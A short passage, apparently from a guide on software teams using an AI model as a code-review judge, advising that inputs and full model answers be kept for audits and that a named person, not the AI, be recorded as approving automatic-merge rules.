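The team should save the inputs and the model's complete answer, because running the model again may produce a different verdict, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the team used. If the code later turns out to handle the year 1900 incorrectly, an investigator can use these records to see whether the requirement omitted the century rule, the tests never covered 1900, or the model missed a failure in the log. The model's explanation may help, but the investigator should check it against the inputs.

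When no person approves individual changes, the last row has to name whoever approved the rule for merging them. With "Approved by the AI" in that row, nobody would be responsible for explaining why the team considered the judge good enough, or for withdrawing the rule when it fails.
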